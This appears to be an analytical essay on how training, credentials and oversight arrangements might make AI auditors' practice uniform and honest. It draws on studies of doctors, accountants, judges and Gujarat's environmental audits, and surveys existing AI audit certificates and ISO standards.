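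The average gap was 11.3% of assets. Sharing an auditor narrowed it by about 0.1% of assets, or roughly a hundredth of the gap. Francis and colleagues also followed pairs in which one company switched to the other's auditor, which they consider a stronger test. The gap in those pairs narrowed by about 0.4% of assets, still only 3 or 4% of the average gap. They point out that 0.4% of assets would change the typical company's operating return by 5.5%, which investors would notice.

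Both descriptions are fair. Most of the gap exists because companies are different, and an auditor can only influence accounts that the company prepares. The effect on the accounts is therefore likely to be smaller than the difference between two audit firms' methods. Francis and colleagues also found no effect on cash flows, which supports their explanation because cash flows leave much less room for judgement. However, when companies stopped sharing an auditor, their accounts did not grow further apart. This result does not fit the explanation, and the researchers say they cannot account for it. Perhaps companies keep the old auditor's methods after changing auditors.

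The same paper gives an example of how a firm's own guidance spreads to its clients. American companies had to disclose certain estimates of fair value, and some added a statement that the figures were unreliable. Ernst & Young's clients were four times as likely to do this as clients of other national firms. The firm's guidance included an example of such a statement, and its clients copied the wording almost exactly.

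Later research broadly supports the finding. *Auditor style and financial reporting similarity* uses a different measure, the number of line items that two companies' annual reports share, and again companies with the same auditor are more alike. It is less clear whether style should be studied at the level of the firm. In work on American audit partners, Frost cites studies from other countries in which the individual who signs the audit also has a distinct style, although some of the evidence leaves it unclear whether the individual matters more than the local office.

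Francis and colleagues found only weak and inconsistent signs of a house style at firms outside the Big 4. They had predicted this, because a large firm can spread the cost of writing detailed rules over many clients and has more staff whose work it must keep consistent.

### Longer study and a written code

A credential could make people work better or more alike because of what they must learn to get it. Researchers were able to test this when American states raised the education requirement for a licence as a certified public accountant (CPA). The requirement rose from 120 semester hours of college study, usually four years' worth, to 150, which in effect added a fifth year. In a summary for the Cato Institute, John Barrios writes that the stated aim was to bring better accountants into the profession, and that all 54 American jurisdictions now have the rule.

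US states adopted the 150-hour education rule for accountants at different times, so Barrios (2021), in *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality*, could compare accountants who qualified under the rule with those who had not needed the extra hours. The rule reduced entry to the profession, deterring strong candidates as well as weak ones. The Center of the American Experiment's *Study finds increasing licensing requirements does not improve the quality of services* quotes his estimate of a 15% fall in first-time candidates for the exam. Barrios found no difference between the two groups on labour-market measures of quality. The groups left public accounting at similar rates and wrote about equally well.

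In a later study of the same rule, *Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor Markets*, Sutherland (2023) reports that the number of minority candidates fell by 13% more than the number of other candidates. A summary of that research, also from the Cato Institute, suggests why quality did not improve. Most states let candidates take the extra 30 hours in any subject, so they could meet the requirement without learning any more accounting.

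These results give a government little reason to expect much from an extra year of unspecified study. They are weaker evidence about licences in general, because the accountants in both groups were licensed. They also don't show whether the extra year made accountants more alike, since two people can have similar careers and still disagree about whether a client has booked a sale too early.

A code of ethics is a cheaper way to influence conduct. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for people who work in computing. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short descriptions of ethical problems at work and asked what they would do. The decisions of participants who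 were told to consider the code did not differ observably from those of a control group.

With 168 participants, the researchers could have missed a small effect. The problems were also hypothetical, so nobody stood to lose a client or a job by answering well, and participants in both groups may have given the answer they thought respectable. More importantly, the experiment tested the text of a code on its own. It didn't measure the added effect of knowing that colleagues have read the code too and that a professional body may expel members who break it.

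### Training, employer and credential compared

The main results are these:

| Possible source of similar practice | Study | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| A two-week course | Ash and colleagues | Votes against agencies rose by 16 to 17 percentage points |
| The region of a doctor's residency | Chen and colleagues | 7% difference in spending overall, 29% in the first seven years, none detectable after 16 |
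| An auditor's training and experience | Short and colleagues | Less trained and less experienced teams recorded fewer violations |
| The region where a doctor works | Molitor | Explains 60 to 80% of differences between regions |
| The audit firm | Francis and colleagues | Gap between clients' accruals narrowed by 0.1 to 0.4% of assets, from an average of 11.3% |
| An extra year of study for a licence | Barrios | No difference on the available measures of quality |
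| Reading a code of ethics | McNamara and colleagues | No observed difference in decisions |

This table does not justify ranking the three sources with the workplace first, because only Molitor's study measures a doctor's habits and her surroundings on the same scale, and his figure applies only to differences between regions. *Variation in Physician Practice Styles within and across Emergency Departments* cites a finding that rates of caesarean section vary twice as much within regions as between them. If heart-attack treatment follows a similar pattern, a cardiologist's region explains most of the difference between Miami and Minneapolis but much less of the difference between her and the cardiologist in the next office. The one-third share that Molitor attributes to the doctor also includes her preferences and experience, so it is an upper limit on what her training contributed to the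 regional differences.

Training can also have a large effect on each person but account for little of the variation among them. The judges' course moved votes on agencies by about half a standard deviation, which social scientists would usually consider substantial. If half the judges had attended and the judges were otherwise alike, the course would account for p(1 − p)d² of the variance in votes, where p is the share who attended and d is the effect in standard deviations. That is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5² ≈ 0.06, or 6%. Most of the other 94% would come from differences between the cases, which judges should take into account.

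A bigger problem with using these studies to dismiss training is that the people in most of them already had years of training in common. Every cardiologist in Molitor's data had completed a three-year fellowship in cardiovascular disease, and all would have recognised a heart attack and known it was an emergency. Molitor studied a choice on which trained cardiologists disagree, because a choice on which they agree would have shown no variation to explain. Their common training influenced what they did alike, which the study was not designed to measure. The accounting studies have the same limitation. Francis and colleagues show that firms differ within a licensed profession, but they can't show how much more the firms would differ without the licence.

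Measuring the effect of basic training requires comparing trained and untrained people who do the same job. Licensing laws make such comparisons rare in medicine and accounting. Of the studies here, the factory audits come closest to this comparison, and training did make a difference there. AI auditing has no licence, so people who have taken a course and people who haven't already do the same work. It is therefore a better field than medicine for studying basic training, provided that both groups take a proficiency test and not just a questionnaire.

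The studies therefore partly support DiMaggio and Powell's idea of normative pressure. Training can change what professionals do, sometimes for years. But where a profession has not settled a question, professionals who move tend to adopt much of the local practice. Longer general training also does not seem to make professionals better at their work.

### Which findings apply to AI auditors

The workplace probably influences AI auditors more than it does cardiologists. A cardiologist who moves finds much the same drugs and usually the same equipment, while an AI auditor who moves may have different tools, a different budget and a different amount of time. An auditor may also have two workplaces, since evaluators embedded at a developer spend their days in its offices among its staff. If they adapt as fast as Molitor's cardiologists did, a year is long enough for them to start treating the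 developer's habits as normal. That is a guess from a very different occupation, but a developer or evaluator could check it by giving embedded staff the same prepared case at the start and end of their stay.

Doctors in Molitor's study adapted more when they moved somewhere that did more procedures. Auditors may instead find it easier to learn to do less, because an audit firm that has agreed a fixed fee pays for any extra test itself, while hospitals can often charge for an extra procedure.

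House style should matter at the accounting firms entering AI auditing. Financial auditing standards left the Big 4 enough freedom to develop different rules, and the standards for AI audits leave far more. Accenture or a Big 4 firm could write a manual and require thousands of employees to follow it. The specialist evaluators are much smaller, more like the firms at which Francis and colleagues found little sign of a house style. Their work may vary with the individual auditor or project leader. In that case, a shared course would do more to make practice uniform among the small evaluators than among the large firms, which will train people in their own methods anyway.

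Of these results, the effect on judges is the least likely to be as large among AI auditors. A federal judge has her job for life, no client, and wide freedom to decide close cases, so if a two-week economics course persuades her, she can apply it as soon as she returns to work. An AI auditor who learns a new test on a course has to persuade a manager to pay for the time and a client to give her access before she can use it. The judges' course also drew on price theory, which economists had taught from textbooks for decades, while AI auditing has no comparable theory to teach.

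Persuasive teaching can also spread without improving anyone's work. Other judges did not cite the trained judges' opinions more often after the course, so by that measure the opinions were no more useful. But Ash and colleagues mention earlier research by Michael Baye and Joshua Wright, which found that parties were less likely to appeal antitrust decisions by judges with economics training. Those judges may have got technical cases right more often, or may just have written reasons that were harder to attack.

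The factory audits resemble AI audits most closely in their commercial arrangements. I expect the benefit of training to carry over to AI audits for faults that auditors already know about.

A factory inspector who learns that a locked fire exit is a violation will recognise the next one she sees. But training won't have taught her, or an AI auditor, to find kinds of faults that their teachers had never seen, and such faults are far more common in AI than in factories.

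Judging by the 150-hour rule, requiring AI auditors to complete another year of general study would bring little benefit and would keep out some of the few people who have done this work before, probably including good ones. Requiring them to find planted faults in a model would be a different kind of entry requirement, and neither Barrios nor Sutherland tested anything like it.

McNamara and colleagues studied software developers and students, who have much in common with technical evaluators. Their result suggests that publishing a code for evaluators will change little if ignoring it has no consequences. A field experiment in Gujarat, which changed who chose and paid the auditors, provides stronger evidence on auditors' conduct.

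Because AI auditing lacks settled methods, a course has less to teach, and each workplace has more questions to answer in its own way. In both Molitor's study and Weng and colleagues', the doctors who moved joined colleagues who already had firm habits. But the first AI auditor at a new firm has no such colleagues. She will probably do what she learned on her course or in her last job, and the people hired after her will adapt to that. A course that reaches the first few auditors at each firm could therefore have more influence than the same course ten years later, whether or not what it teaches is correct.

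## What keeps credentialed auditors to a common standard when the client pays?

An auditor who has learned to recognise a fault still has to report it, often to a company that pays her and may hire her again. Short and colleagues found that factory auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier paid them, and many AI evaluators work under similar conditions. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), the developers of the most advanced models largely decide who tests them and who pays. Even if an evaluator's fee doesn't depend on what she finds, she may lose the next contract if her report is unfavourable.

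### Opinion shopping

Opinion shopping is a client's search for the auditor most likely to give a favourable conclusion. Suppose a developer has a deficient system and could hire any of five auditors. Each would pass the system with probability 20%, and their mistakes are independent of one another. If the developer can try them in turn and keep the failures to itself, it finds a pass with probability

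1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67, or 67%.

If all five judged alike, a second attempt would give the same verdict as the first, and the probability would stay at 20%. Uniform practice would cut the developer's chances by more than two-thirds, although no auditor had become any better at finding faults. (If all five missed the same fault, of course, the system would pass every time.)

Shared training would probably put a persistent developer's chance of getting a pass for a deficient system between 20% and 67%. If the five auditors judged alike on half of all deficient systems and independently on the rest, the chance would be 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.67 ≈ 44%.

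The average also matters less than the most lenient auditor in the market, and a credential does little to prevent shopping if that auditor can ignore it. Suppose four of the five would each pass the deficient system with probability 10% and the fifth with probability 60%. The average is still 20%, but the chance of finding at least one pass rises to 1 − 0.9⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 74%. If a course made the first four auditors perfect, the developer could still go to the fifth and get a pass 60% of the time.

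Customers who rely on the pass are worse off too. Suppose half of all systems are deficient, and each auditor passes a sound system 80% of the time and a deficient one 20% of the time. Without shopping, one pass in five goes to a deficient system. If every developer tries up to five auditors, nearly all the sound systems pass, but so do 67% of the deficient ones, and two passes in five go to deficient systems.

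A developer that shopped for a favorable audit of a deficient system would pay for 3.4 audits on average. Repeating audits would be hard with evaluators who spend months inside the company, as they now do at OpenAI and Anthropic. In that case, the developer would more likely shop before the work began, by asking candidates what they intended to test and how they had reported on other companies.

### When leniency pays

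An auditor may also be lenient without any shopping, to keep a client she already has. Let G be what she gains from leniency, L the value of the credential she would lose if caught, and p the chance of detection. If she cares only about money, she keeps to the standard when

p × L > G.

If a lenient report keeps a client worth $2 million to an auditor and losing her credential would cost her $10 million, the chance of detection must exceed 20% for the expected loss to outweigh the gain. At 10%, the expected loss is $1 million, so leniency pays. Many auditors would refuse anyway, but below 20% the standard depends on their conscience.

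A lenient audit is caught only if somebody checks it and the check finds the problem. A regulator that rechecks 40% of audits and spots half of the lenient ones it rechecks has a 20% chance of catching any given lenient audit, which is slightly too low.

The size of L depends on what an auditor can do without the credential. Losing a licence ends her career as an auditor, but if she loses a voluntary certificate, she loses only the extra business it brought. If that business is worth $1 million, checking cannot deter her from misconduct that gains her $2 million, because she would come out ahead even if she were certain to be caught. A well-known AI evaluator such as METR also has a reputation to lose, which may be worth far more than any certificate, but a new firm has little reputation or certificate business to lose.

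The detection chance needed for deterrence changes when the firm gains and the individual bears the loss. Suppose the firm keeps the $2 million, while the auditor who signs the report gets a $100,000 bonus for keeping the client but would lose a licence worth $10 million to her if caught. A detection chance above 1% (0.1/10) is enough to deter her, but no chance deters the firm, because it loses nothing if she is caught. Above 1%, she should refuse to sign, even though the firm should want her to sign.

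Whether the risk of discipline deters her from signing depends on what the firm can do to her. If she would lose her job by refusing, and that job is worth $1 million more than her next best offer, her gain from signing rises to $1.1 million and the chance of detection must exceed 11% to deter her. If the firm offers her the whole $2 million, the threshold is back at 20%. The firm could also give the work to someone with less to lose, such as a partner about to retire. So if a professional body can discipline only individuals, the firm can still look for someone more willing to sign.

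### Certified auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to choose and pay auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the High Court introduced environmental audits in 1996. Factories with high pollution potential had to hire a private audit firm every year to measure their emissions and send the results to the state regulator.

These auditors had credentials, and the requirements they faced were stricter than those in many proposals for AI auditors. Each team of four needed degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and at least two members needed a year's experience. The regulator recertified teams every two years and could withdraw certification for false reports. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row.

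The system still worked badly. Auditors and factories told researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), and plants that disclosed a payment had paid about 24,000 on average. An honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely read them.

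Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change these arrangements at about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The other plants carried on as before. The experiment covered the audits of 2009 and 2010, and it changed four things:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor;
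- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover an honest audit;
- staff from engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks;
- in the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

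Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that they might. The auditors had reported particulates, an air pollutant, above the legal limit at only 7% of these plants, while the back-checks found 59%. The auditors had also reported 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where the back-checks found 19%. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

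The new arrangements reduced this false reporting by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new scheme. Differences in training between firms cannot explain that gap, nor can the possibility that the scheme attracted more honest firms.

The factories then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to shut down. Some auditors still reported falsely, however. Under the new scheme, auditors put 39% of particulate readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

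Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment could not measure how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. A plant could still look for an auditor with a reputation for leniency if assignment were not random, and an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings if there were no back-checks. Some separate evidence supports accuracy pay, since reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when that pay was introduced, but other things could have changed at the same time.

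The results would transfer imperfectly to AI. Back-checkers in Gujarat used the same equipment and standard procedures as the auditors, so a large discrepancy was hard to excuse. Two evaluators who disagree about whether a model deceives its users may have used different tests. Random assignment also requires interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, whereas the few organisations that examine frontier models specialise in different risks, and it would make little sense to send a biosecurity group to test a monitoring system. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when an auditor must first get to know the client, and these longer assignments would suit AI developers better.

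But none of these differences affects the main finding, that certified auditors misreported when the client chose and paid them, even though the rules allowed for decertification. The regulator could punish false reports but hardly ever looked for them, so in the condition above, L was large and p was close to zero.

### Responsible Care

Some professional bodies rely on shared values and the fear of embarrassment. The American chemical industry tried this after a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Polls showed that the public blamed the whole industry, and in 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

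The programme consisted of ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to work on reducing waste, for example, without specifying by how much. Each company assessed its own progress every year and its chief executive signed the result, which no outsider had to verify. The association could expel members but had not expelled anyone for breaking the codes, an approach one of its board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

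In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox compared members with non-members, using official data on toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each facility's total with the level expected for its size and type of production.

Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, and members improved more slowly than non-members after the programme began. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the difference in improvement was no longer distinguishable from zero, so the study is stronger evidence that the programme didn't help than that it did harm. Toxic emissions from the chemical industry as a whole fell by nearly half over the period, so the programme would have looked like a success to anyone who checked only the total.

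The study is also one of the few direct tests of DiMaggio and Powell's three pressures in an association that used no formal penalties. The pressures came from executives who met often enough to shame laggards, codes that expressed new values, and workshops that spread methods that worked. King and Lenox concluded that these pressures were too weak to overcome opportunism. A company with a poor record could join to improve its reputation and then do little, and membership made it harder for outsiders to tell such companies from the rest.

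An association of AI auditors could attract lenient firms for the same reason. But a person who has spent years qualifying may care more about her colleagues' opinion than a chemical company cares about its competitors' opinion. King and Lenox also measured only emissions, which members may have reported more honestly than non-members did.

They contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the nuclear industry's own safety body, which another researcher had judged highly successful. The institute was backed by a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice gave the commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

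The chemical industry later moved in the same direction. Basta says in the trade magazine *Chemical Processing* that the programme includes mandatory compliance and auditing. King later concluded, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

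### How accountancy checks its members

Accountancy has had longer than most occupations to work on this problem, and it uses three kinds of check.

American accounting firms that audit private companies generally undergo peer review every three years, in which another accounting firm examines a sample of their work. The reviewer knows the work well, but the firm under review normally chooses and pays the reviewer, so the reviewer has the same conflict of interest that the review is meant to address.

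Professional bodies also discipline their members. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants can suspend or expel a member who breaks its code. It cannot take away the member's licence, which a state board issues, so an expelled member may be able to keep working. Discipline tends to start with a complaint, and a client who received a lenient audit has no reason to make one.

In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation outside the profession's control, to oversee auditors of companies listed in the United States. The board decides which firms may do this work, investigates them and can fine or bar them. Even without a complaint, it inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and the others at least once every three years. Congress did not change who hires the auditor. Three former chairmen of the Securities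 and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, had testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but the law did not require it.

The board's inspectors choose audits mainly by risk, with some picked at random. Their most serious finding is that the auditor did not have enough evidence for its opinion, which does not necessarily mean that the client's accounts were wrong. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency at the six largest firms. The latest results came out on 13 August 2026:

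| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Audits inspected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 64 |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% | 64 |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 64 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 64 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 27 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 29 |

Licensed accountants evidently still do a good deal of inadequate work. All these firms employ licensed accountants who apply the same standards, yet their rates in 2025 range from 5% to 34%. Some of the spread may be due to differences in clients, and the samples at the two smaller firms are small. In March 2025, PCAOB staff reported a rate of 39% for all firms inspected in 2024. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports 66% for audits of brokerage firms in 2025.

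The Big Four's deficiency rate fell from 20% to 8% in one year, which could mean that inspection works. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) gives reasons for doubt. On the earlier trend, the rate would have fallen only to between 14% and 17%. The SEC had also replaced all but one of the board's members and cut the board's budget and staff. Firms can privately review a draft of their report and ask the board to remove findings. Last year's four reports all had the same date, but this year's are spread over nine weeks, and the post suggests that some firms may have had findings removed.

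The post admits that this is speculation, and nobody outside the process can check it. But other countries have not seen the same improvement. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* covers a survey of regulators in 52 jurisdictions who inspect members of the same six international networks. The three-year average rate of findings rose from 30% to 33%. If American inspectors did become more lenient, the falling deficiency rate would reflect a lower chance of detection, and auditors would have less reason to be careful.

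An AI auditors' body could easily copy the board's practice of keeping its criticisms of a firm's quality controls confidential for 12 months, then publishing them if the firm has not dealt with them. PCAOB (2026) announced two such expanded reports on 1 September. A firm can avoid embarrassment by fixing the problem, so it has a reason to act before anyone imposes a penalty.

### Cheating in the examinations

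Accountants have also cheated on the training that is supposed to make them reliable. In June 2022 EY admitted that, over several years, many of its American audit staff had cheated on ethics examinations and on courses they needed to keep their licences. Bloomberg Tax's *EY Pays $100 Million SEC Fine Over CPA Ethics Exam Cheaters* (2022) reports that almost 50 shared answers to the ethics examination and hundreds more cheated on other courses. EY also told investigators that it had no current problem with cheating when it had already received a report of it. The $100 million penalty was the largest the SEC had ever imposed on an audit firm, according to the commission's *Ernst & Young to Pay $100 Million Penalty for Employees Cheating* (2022).

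KPMG's Dutch firm paid a $25 million penalty for exam cheating in April 2024, a record for the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Ho (2024), in *US Audit Regulator Imposes Record Penalty on KPMG Netherlands for Exam Cheating*, reports that more than 500 of the firm's professionals shared answers to internal tests between 2017 and 2022, on subjects including auditing standards, ethics and independence. According to PCAOB (2024), the firm told investigators it knew nothing of the cheating until a whistleblower came forward in July 2022, although members of its two senior boards had shared answers themselves. The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings.

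The oversight board penalised both the firm and KPMG's former head of assurance in the Netherlands, whom it fined $150,000 and barred from the work for life. Penalising both avoids the problem of a firm benefiting from misconduct while only its staff risk punishment. The staff who only shared answers had faced little risk for five years, and had saved only some time by doing so.

These cases are evidence against treating a certificate as proof of what its holder knows. They also show that peer influence can undermine professional standards. Hundreds of people at one firm, who had the same training and code of ethics and plenty of contact with each other, shared test answers. By April 2024 the board had penalised nine firms for similar failures since 2021.

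AI makes such tests easier to cheat on. A partner at KPMG Australia, who was also a registered company auditor, uploaded a training manual to an AI tool to answer a question in a test about using AI. The Irish Times' *KPMG partner in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test* (2026) reports that the partner was fined A$10,000 and had to retake the test. KPMG found the cheating through its own monitoring. An exam for AI auditors will need supervision, or practical tasks in which candidates may use any tools they would use at work.

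### What a professional body can do without choosing the auditor

A professional body can supervise its own examinations, publish a pass mark and expel members who ignore it. It can organise peer review and choose the reviewers itself, so that firms cannot pick friendly ones. It can also make opinion shopping harder by requiring members, as accountants already do, to ask the previous auditor about any disagreements before accepting a client. If every auditor in the five-auditor example learned of the earlier failures and took them seriously, the developer's chance of a pass would fall from 67% towards 20%.

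All of this works only on members, and where auditing needs no licence, an expelled auditor can keep her clients. The professional body therefore depends on others to make its credential valuable. Lawmakers could require it, insurers could charge more for uncertified audits, or large customers could refuse to accept such audits.

A professional body could employ people to carry out back-checks and could judge the results, but the checkers would need the same access to the model as the original auditor. The developer controls that access and would have to agree to it in advance. It might do so if the body's members jointly refused contracts that didn't allow back-checks.

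The professional body can assign auditors or set their fees only if developers agree or someone compels them to. It could draw names at random from a list of qualified firms, and developers that wanted a credible report might volunteer, but a developer with something to hide would not. The White House Accord leaves each company to hire its own auditor, so a change would have to come from a regulator or from an independent fund of the kind some people propose for verification organisations.

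A professional body could run the back-checks, one of the four changes in Gujarat, if it had access, and could reward accuracy with grades or honours instead of money. Random assignment and central payment require control over who appoints and pays the auditor. Duflo and colleagues expected back-checks to give only weak incentives without random assignment, because clients would still hire auditors known for leniency. A professional body that starts with back-checks alone would be testing that prediction, and should compare the results of auditors chosen by clients with those of any it managed to assign.

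## What training and credentials can an AI auditor obtain today?

The White House Accord requires no credential, but AI auditors can choose from at least seven. Most examine candidates on managing AI inside a company. People who test frontier models tend to learn through research programmes and on the job instead.

### Certificates for individuals

ISACA, an international association for people who audit and secure computer systems, offers a certificate for auditors called Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA). According to ISACA's *AI auditing needs leaders. Become one*, candidates must hold either CISA, its main qualification for information systems auditors, or one of a list of accounting and internal-audit titles together with a role in IT audit or advice. The list includes titles held by certified accountants in Nigeria and Hong Kong. A machine-learning researcher who has tested frontier models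 for five years cannot apply without CISA or one of the listed titles.

According to ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?*, 33% of the exam covers governance and risk, 46% covers AI operations, such as data management, change control and incident response, and 21% covers audit techniques, including the use of AI to carry out audits. About half of the 23 skills ISACA lists concern an organisation's policies, programmes and controls. One is to check that models are "aligned", a word ISACA uses quite differently from AI safety researchers, to mean that the models fit the company's business objectives and procedures.

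Candidates need 450 points on a scale from 200 to 800, and according to ISACA's candidate guide, only the total counts, with no minimum for each part. AI operations makes up 46% of the 90 questions. If its seven topics had equal shares, about six questions would cover testing techniques, and a candidate could get all six wrong and still pass comfortably.

ISACA added a second certificate, Advanced in AI Risk (AAIR), in April 2026. ISACA's *New AAIR credential equips IT risk professionals* describes it as a qualification for people who manage AI risk. The skills listed in ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIR exam?* include developing a risk framework and recommending responses to risks. A company's own staff would normally do this work, and an independent auditor would check it. ISACA can revoke either certificate if the holder breaks its code of ethics or neglects further training, as its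 *How do I maintain my AAIA?* and *How do I maintain my AAIR?* explain. The association has more than 195,000 members and 230 local chapters, through which its AI auditors can learn what their peers do.

The IAPP, an association that developed around privacy law, certifies AI Governance Professionals (AIGP). Its *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) lists no entry qualification and recommends at least 30 hours of study. The syllabus covers the laws and standards that apply to AI, and how to manage its development and use. One sample question, which many people could answer without studying, asks when an AI system is explainable. The correct answer is when humans can understand its input, output and functioning.

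The engineers' association IEEE offers a certification in AI ethics called CertifAIEd. Its course teaches IEEE's own criteria for accountability, transparency, privacy and algorithmic bias. IEEE recommends the certification to human-resources staff, insurance underwriters and legislators as well as developers, which means that many holders may never do an audit.

ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes audit criteria for AI systems, is the most open to newcomers. Anyone can take its free training and sit an examination. Its highest title, Certified Auditor, requires a series of examinations and the course described in *Foundations of Independent Audit of AI Systems*, which covers ForHumanity's criteria and the roles of auditors and the companies they audit. ForHumanity also teaches courses on particular laws, including British data-protection law and New York City's rules on automated hiring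 tools.

The audit firm BABL AI sells five courses on machine learning, risk assessment, governance, statistical testing and audit practice. Anyone may take them, according to BABL AI's *AI and Algorithm Certificate Program*. To become a Certified AI & Algorithm Auditor, a student must also complete a practical project and pass an exam based on case studies. The sample case in BABL AI's *AI & Algorithm Auditor Certificate Program Handbook* (2024) is a program that ranks job applicants by comparing their CVs with a job description. BABL AI says its training prepares people to work under a more experienced auditor, not alone.

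In March 2026 BABL brought its material to a wider audience by launching a certificate with the Association of Governance, Risk and Compliance (AGRC). AGRC's *New professional certification equips GRC professionals* (2026) lists lawyers, internal auditors and policy staff among the intended students.

The conditions for the main certificates are:

| Credential | Issuer | Entry | Examination | Renewal |
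|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced in AI Audit | ISACA | CISA, or a listed audit or accounting title with an IT audit or advisory role | 90 multiple-choice questions in 2.5 hours | 10 hours of AI education a year and 30 over three years |
| Advanced in AI Risk | ISACA | Experience in IT risk or advice, and one of 25 other certifications | 90 questions | 30 hours of education over three years |
| AI Governance Professional | IAPP | No qualification listed | 100 multiple-choice questions in three hours | 20 credits of continuing education |
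| CertifAIEd Professional | IEEE | One year of work experience with AI | Course and examination | Every three years |
| Certified Auditor | ForHumanity | Foundations course, open to anyone | Series of examinations | – |
| Certified AI & Algorithm Auditor | BABL AI | Five courses and a practical project | About 40 multiple-choice and short-answer questions | Yearly, by refresher examination or further education |

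Few figures are available on how many people hold these credentials. IEEE's public registry had about 195 entries in October 2026, including a few duplicates, and only about 20 showed any further qualification, such as lead assessor. White, in *Caitlyn Tobey receives the IAPP's 100,000th certification*, gives a much larger number for the IAPP, but that number includes all the association's privacy certifications.

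Each of these certificates could make practice more uniform among its own holders without making it more uniform across certificates. IEEE teaches its own ethical criteria, ForHumanity its own audit criteria and BABL mainly its own method of assessing risk, so if a developer hired one auditor from each, the three might well examine different things. Their conduct would have more in common, at least between ForHumanity and BABL, because BABL's certified auditors must sign ForHumanity's code of ethics.

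ISACA's entry rule is also stricter than the others. People who earn its audit certificate already have a background in audit or accounting, and that shared background may explain much of any similarity in their later work.

### Standards for management systems and certifiers

Lead-auditor certificates belong to a separate system based on international standards. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes by which an organisation develops or uses AI. A company that wants to be certified hires a certification body, which sends a team of auditors, headed by a lead auditor, to compare the company's arrangements with the standard.

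ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, applies to bodies that certify AI management systems. It sets requirements for the audit process and for auditors' competence, independence and confidentiality, according to *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025) from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW). These audits require technical, legal, ethical and audit skills, as well as knowledge of the client's industry. Few people have all of these, so a certification body will usually need a team.

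BSI (2025), Britain's national standards body, presented ISO/IEC 42006 as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. It said that hundreds of British firms offered AI assurance and that many of them also developed AI. BSI sells certification against ISO/IEC 42001, so it stands to gain if customers insist on certifiers who meet ISO/IEC 42006. Its complaint about inconsistent auditors is still plausible, because AI auditors' methods vary so much.

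An accreditation body then checks the certifier. In September 2025, UKAS, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, had nearly finished assessing seven certification bodies, including BSI's certification business and Desai's firm, Schellman. Another 12 had applications in progress. UKAS was also observing audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. Observing audits could do more for uniform practice than an examination, because the assessor sees what auditors do with a real client. In the United States, Inside Public Accounting's *Aprio Earns Accreditation for AI Governance Certification* (2026) reports that the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) accredited Aprio, an Atlanta accounting firm, effective 24 April.

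A third standard, ISO/IEC 17024, governs organisations that certify people. According to TRECCERT, a company that sells professional certifications, the standard requires certifiers to base their assessments on an analysis of the job, keep their examinations secure and reliable, decide impartially and check that certificate holders remain competent. TRECCERT says its lead-auditor certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 was the first for that standard to gain ANAB accreditation. Candidates can take the examination online under remote supervision, and the regular price is €699.

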